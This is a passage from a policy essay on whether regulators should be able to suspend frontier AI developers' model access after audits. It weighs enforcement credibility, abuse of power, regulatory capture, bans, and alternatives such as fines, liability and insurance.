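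Officials may also lack the information they need to weigh such complicated trade-offs. Amodei raises this objection himself and associates it with the economist Friedrich Hayek. He thought it was a good reason to avoid binding rules in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take. He thinks the risks are now clear enough to regulate, and would let officials suspend access over only four of them. That limit makes the danger easier to assess, but officials would still have to estimate how a shutdown would affect customers, and the developer knows far more about those customers than they do.

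### A rule set in advance

A regulator benefits from threatening suspension before a breach, but carrying out the threat afterwards is unpleasant because customers lose a service and investors lose money. Anthropic's recent stock-market listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Many shareholders would therefore object to a suspension of its best model. A developer that expects the regulator to give in has less reason to comply.

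Suppose complying costs the developer *C* and a suspension would cost it *L*. If *p* is the chance that an audit finds the breach and *s* is the chance that the regulator then goes through with the suspension, it pays to comply when

*psL* > *C*.

With invented figures of 5 for *C*, 40 for *L* and 50 per cent for *p*, the developer complies if *s* is above 25 per cent. If officials would back down nine times out of ten, the expected loss is only 2, which is less than *C*, so the developer does better by breaking the promise. A law that fixes the consequence in advance raises *s*. The American law on foreign audit firms seems to have worked partly for this reason.

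A rule fixed early may be wrong. Amodei mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Lobbying can also produce a rule that looks firm but never applies. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that Anthropic's leaked draft bill set such a high threshold for blocking a model that critics doubt anyone would ever use the power. If the critics are right, *s* would be close to zero despite the law. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

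Without a rule, though, the government would probably improvise, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute. A law could specify who decides, on what evidence and by when, and still keep most of its credibility if it let an agency update the technical limits.

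### A power that officials could abuse

Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, said of Amodei's plan, "It's Skynet with a press office." Le Pogam objects that Amodei writes at length about making AI behave well but never explains how to do the same for the officials who could shut it down.

In early 2026, the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* discusses the case, in which a court granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction against the designation. The designation was not a suspension and involved no auditor, but it shows how a government can use a security power against a company during a policy disagreement. The injunction was provisional, and a company can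 lose business before a court acts.

A power to suspend would be more tempting to misuse. An official might only have to mention it to make a developer drop a restriction or hire a political ally. A rival could supply the accusation and then take the suspended company's customers. Westover expects favouritism even from regulators with good intentions. Nobody can write a clear standard for what makes a safety argument convincing, so regulators could treat two similar companies differently and defend both decisions.

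Requiring an independent finding would make the power to suspend access harder to abuse. An official who needs evidence of a specific breach, from an auditor somebody else chose, has fewer pretexts for suspending access than one who can cite national security in a letter. The FRONTIER Act offers less protection, since the Secretary of Commerce could act without a verifier's referral. The Secretary's department would also license the verifiers, so it could pressure them through their licences. Having a separate body issue the licences and a judge make the final decision would make abuse harder, but it would also slow down an urgent suspension.

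The US government suspended Anthropic's models in June without any law written for the purpose, and it could still do this if legislators refused to pass a suspension law. A well-drafted law could rule out some suspensions of this kind, though no procedure protects a company from a government that ignores the courts.

### Auditors, large developers and small firms

Wei, Ezell and colleagues describe regulatory capture as industry co-opting the rules to serve private interests ahead of the public's. Sacks accuses Amodei of this. Axios reports his view that mandatory audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, shares some of this concern. A CDT paper from September warns of capture and "regulatory moats", according to Broadband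 Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

Sacks is right that a fixed cost burdens small firms more. An audit that costs $1 million a year would be about 0.03 per cent of yearly spending for a developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years, the lowest amount in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. For a start-up that spends $20 million a year, it would be 5 per cent.

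A high enough threshold would exempt the start-up. In October, Sacks himself wrote that some ideas in Anthropic's draft bill could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected to the draft's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, because it would eventually cover much smaller firms. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei's November principles would apply only to frontier companies. The two men seem closer on this point than their language suggests. Exempting small developers has a drawback, according to Axios, because safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

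The other half of the objection is that auditors and large developers may come to share interests. Hot Air, a conservative opinion site, alleges that Anthropic, its investors and people close to its founders directly control the institutions on which Amodei's plan would rely. The commentary is hostile, and shared donors and friendships are weak evidence of control. A better-founded version of the complaint comes from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, who points out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. She backed two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, one setting standards for verification organisations and the other creating a register of evaluators.

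Dave Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower one. That is a reason to read Amodei's proposals closely, though a rule that suits the company proposing it can still be a good rule. Anthropic's draft bill does look self-serving in one respect, because it would let companies pay the evaluators who check their models, as Ramzanali and Lenhart report. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also doubts the company's sincerity. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions", and the only federal bill the company had supported did not do what Amodei's essay describes.

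Paying auditors from a central pool, as in the Gujarat experiment, could make them less dependent on the developers they audit. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private auditing industry. Developers would have more trouble influencing government assessors, but a president could more easily pressure those assessors. A reasonable compromise would be a mixed panel, with some members from outside government and a budget that neither the government nor the developers control.

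CDT warns that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risks, so they may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. An auditor that checks only for bioweapon and cyberattack risks could pass a model that discriminates against job applicants.

### Work that moves elsewhere

Rivals do not usually pause when one developer does. In November, while Anthropic was delaying its next model, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth frontier model since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic's delay was voluntary, but customers of a suspended developer could also switch to other suppliers.

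A suspension has worked well if the suspended developer's customers move to one that follows the same rules and has passed its audit, because a safer developer has gained their business. It has failed if they move to a company that takes greater risks and isn't covered by the rules, or if the suspended developer moves its own training abroad.

Moving a frontier training run abroad is difficult because few countries have the necessary power and data centres. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the UK lacks the infrastructure to build superintelligence. Chip export controls narrow the choice further. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants domestic rules combined with those controls and with limits on China's remote use of data centres. These constraints are a fairly good answer to the objection that an American developer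 would move abroad, but they do little about a Chinese developer that already has its own chips.

Governments would need an agreement for that. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Under its November 2025 proposal, the US and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and monitors smaller ones. Members would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. The draft would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify. These limits would apply to everyone, whether or not they had failed an audit, but the same tracking would help countries honour one another's suspensions. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does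 not yet exist.

Governments have so far offered much less. Jefferson Public Radio reports that nearly 30 countries support a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to make AI central to the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 and then develop a global code. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed Burnham's call for a pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. These are statements of aims, and no developer could yet lose access because of them.

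### Those who want a ban

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause the development of advanced AI until the country has comprehensive federal regulations. Sanders compares the situation to racing towards a cliff, where slowing down a little is not enough and "you hit the brakes," according to Common Dreams.

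Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks that Amodei's waiting periods of 60 to 90 days are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

Westover also argues that even a perfect test of whether a model was too dangerous to release would not be enough. He compares relying on one to driving toward a cliff and planning to stop at the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the developer thought. By the time a model failed the test, a hostile state could steal it or the recipe for it. The halt might also come too suddenly for countries to coordinate. And if bad results lead to a halt, companies have a reason to avoid running risky tests and releasing models, so the public would know less about what AI can do.

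As a stopgap, he suggests that developers wait six months before using a new model for AI research, or that governments cap the computing power companies spend on such research. In the long run, he wants an international ban that lasts until scientists know how to build powerful AI safely. If that failed, he would have the US gain time by sabotaging China's efforts, which could start the kind of conflict a ban is supposed to prevent.

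Amodei rejects a general pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. An international ban that included China would largely address the first concern, but it would increase the loss of benefits.

A ban would still require auditors, because somebody would have to judge when a model surpasses human abilities, which may be as hard as judging whether it is safe. A cap on computing is easier to check, which is the best argument for Westover's stopgap. But a developer that exceeded the cap would still need to face some consequence, and cutting off its compute would be an obvious one. Supporters of a ban therefore have reason to want a working power to suspend access, even though they think suspension alone is too little.

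### Other ways to respond to the same breach

The case for suspension also depends on how well milder measures would work. The table shows five of them and a suspension applied to the developer with 140 accounts instead of thirty.

| Measure | What happens to the developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Pays up to $1 million a day under the FRONTIER Act | A large company can afford it |
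| Liability | Pays compensation if a theft leads to harm | Comes after the harm, which may exceed what the company owns |
| Insurance | Pays a higher premium, or has no cover until it closes the accounts | Insurers have little to go on |
| Publication | Has to explain itself to customers, investors and staff | May tell thieves where to look |
| Loss of government contracts | Loses public-sector revenue | Leaves the accounts open; easy to misuse |
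| Suspension | Cannot train or use certain models until it closes the accounts | Can hurt users; officials may hesitate |

Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability, but neither thinks it is enough by itself. Mowshowitz says in thezvi that the incentives are misaligned. One reason is that a company cannot pay more than it has. As an invented example, suppose weak security creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a theft that leads to $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, so society would gain from spending up to that amount to remove the risk. But if the company is worth $1.5 trillion, its expected liability is at most $1.5 billion, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

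Closing 110 accounts costs almost nothing, so the threat of a lawsuit should be enough to make a sensible company do it. But liability does not make a company carry out an expensive repair, such as rebuilding its whole security system. Victims would also have to show that the developer's carelessness led to the harm, which would be difficult if the thief left no record.

Insurers could act earlier, because they would want to count the accounts before setting a premium. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance because insurers would risk their own capital on their assessments, whereas an auditor hired by the developer has a conflict of interest. But a commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks, and predicts that independent verification will provide one.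 Insurers might therefore still need audits, even though insurance is supposed to replace them.

The insurer also has no financial stake in losses above the policy limit. With cover of $10 billion, its expected loss in the example is only $10 million, a tiny fraction of the expected harm. And if the law barred developers from operating without insurance, an insurer that cancelled a policy would in effect be ordering a suspension, even though no public official had weighed the effect on hospitals.

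Publishing the finding is easy and warns people who rely on the developer. The regulator should usually wait to publish until the developer has closed the accounts, so that the report does not help a thief. The regulator also has to receive the finding, and the essay *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* warns that confidentiality agreements could keep an assessor's results from regulators. Even a published finding may change little. Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

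Cancelling government contracts is faster than a lawsuit and needs no control over anyone's chips. It is useful against a developer that sells a lot to the government, but a government that depends on the model would hurt itself by cancelling. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic also shows how easily cancellation can become political.

A developer that closes its accounts within a day of hearing about them does not need to be suspended, and a fine with a published report would be fair. Suspension is useful when a developer would rather pay the fine than fix the fault, or when somebody could steal the weights before the fine is due. None of the other measures in the table directly stops the developer from using a dangerous model in the meantime. That is a good reason to have the power to suspend access, but it should be used only for a short list of irreversible breaches that an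 auditor can verify.
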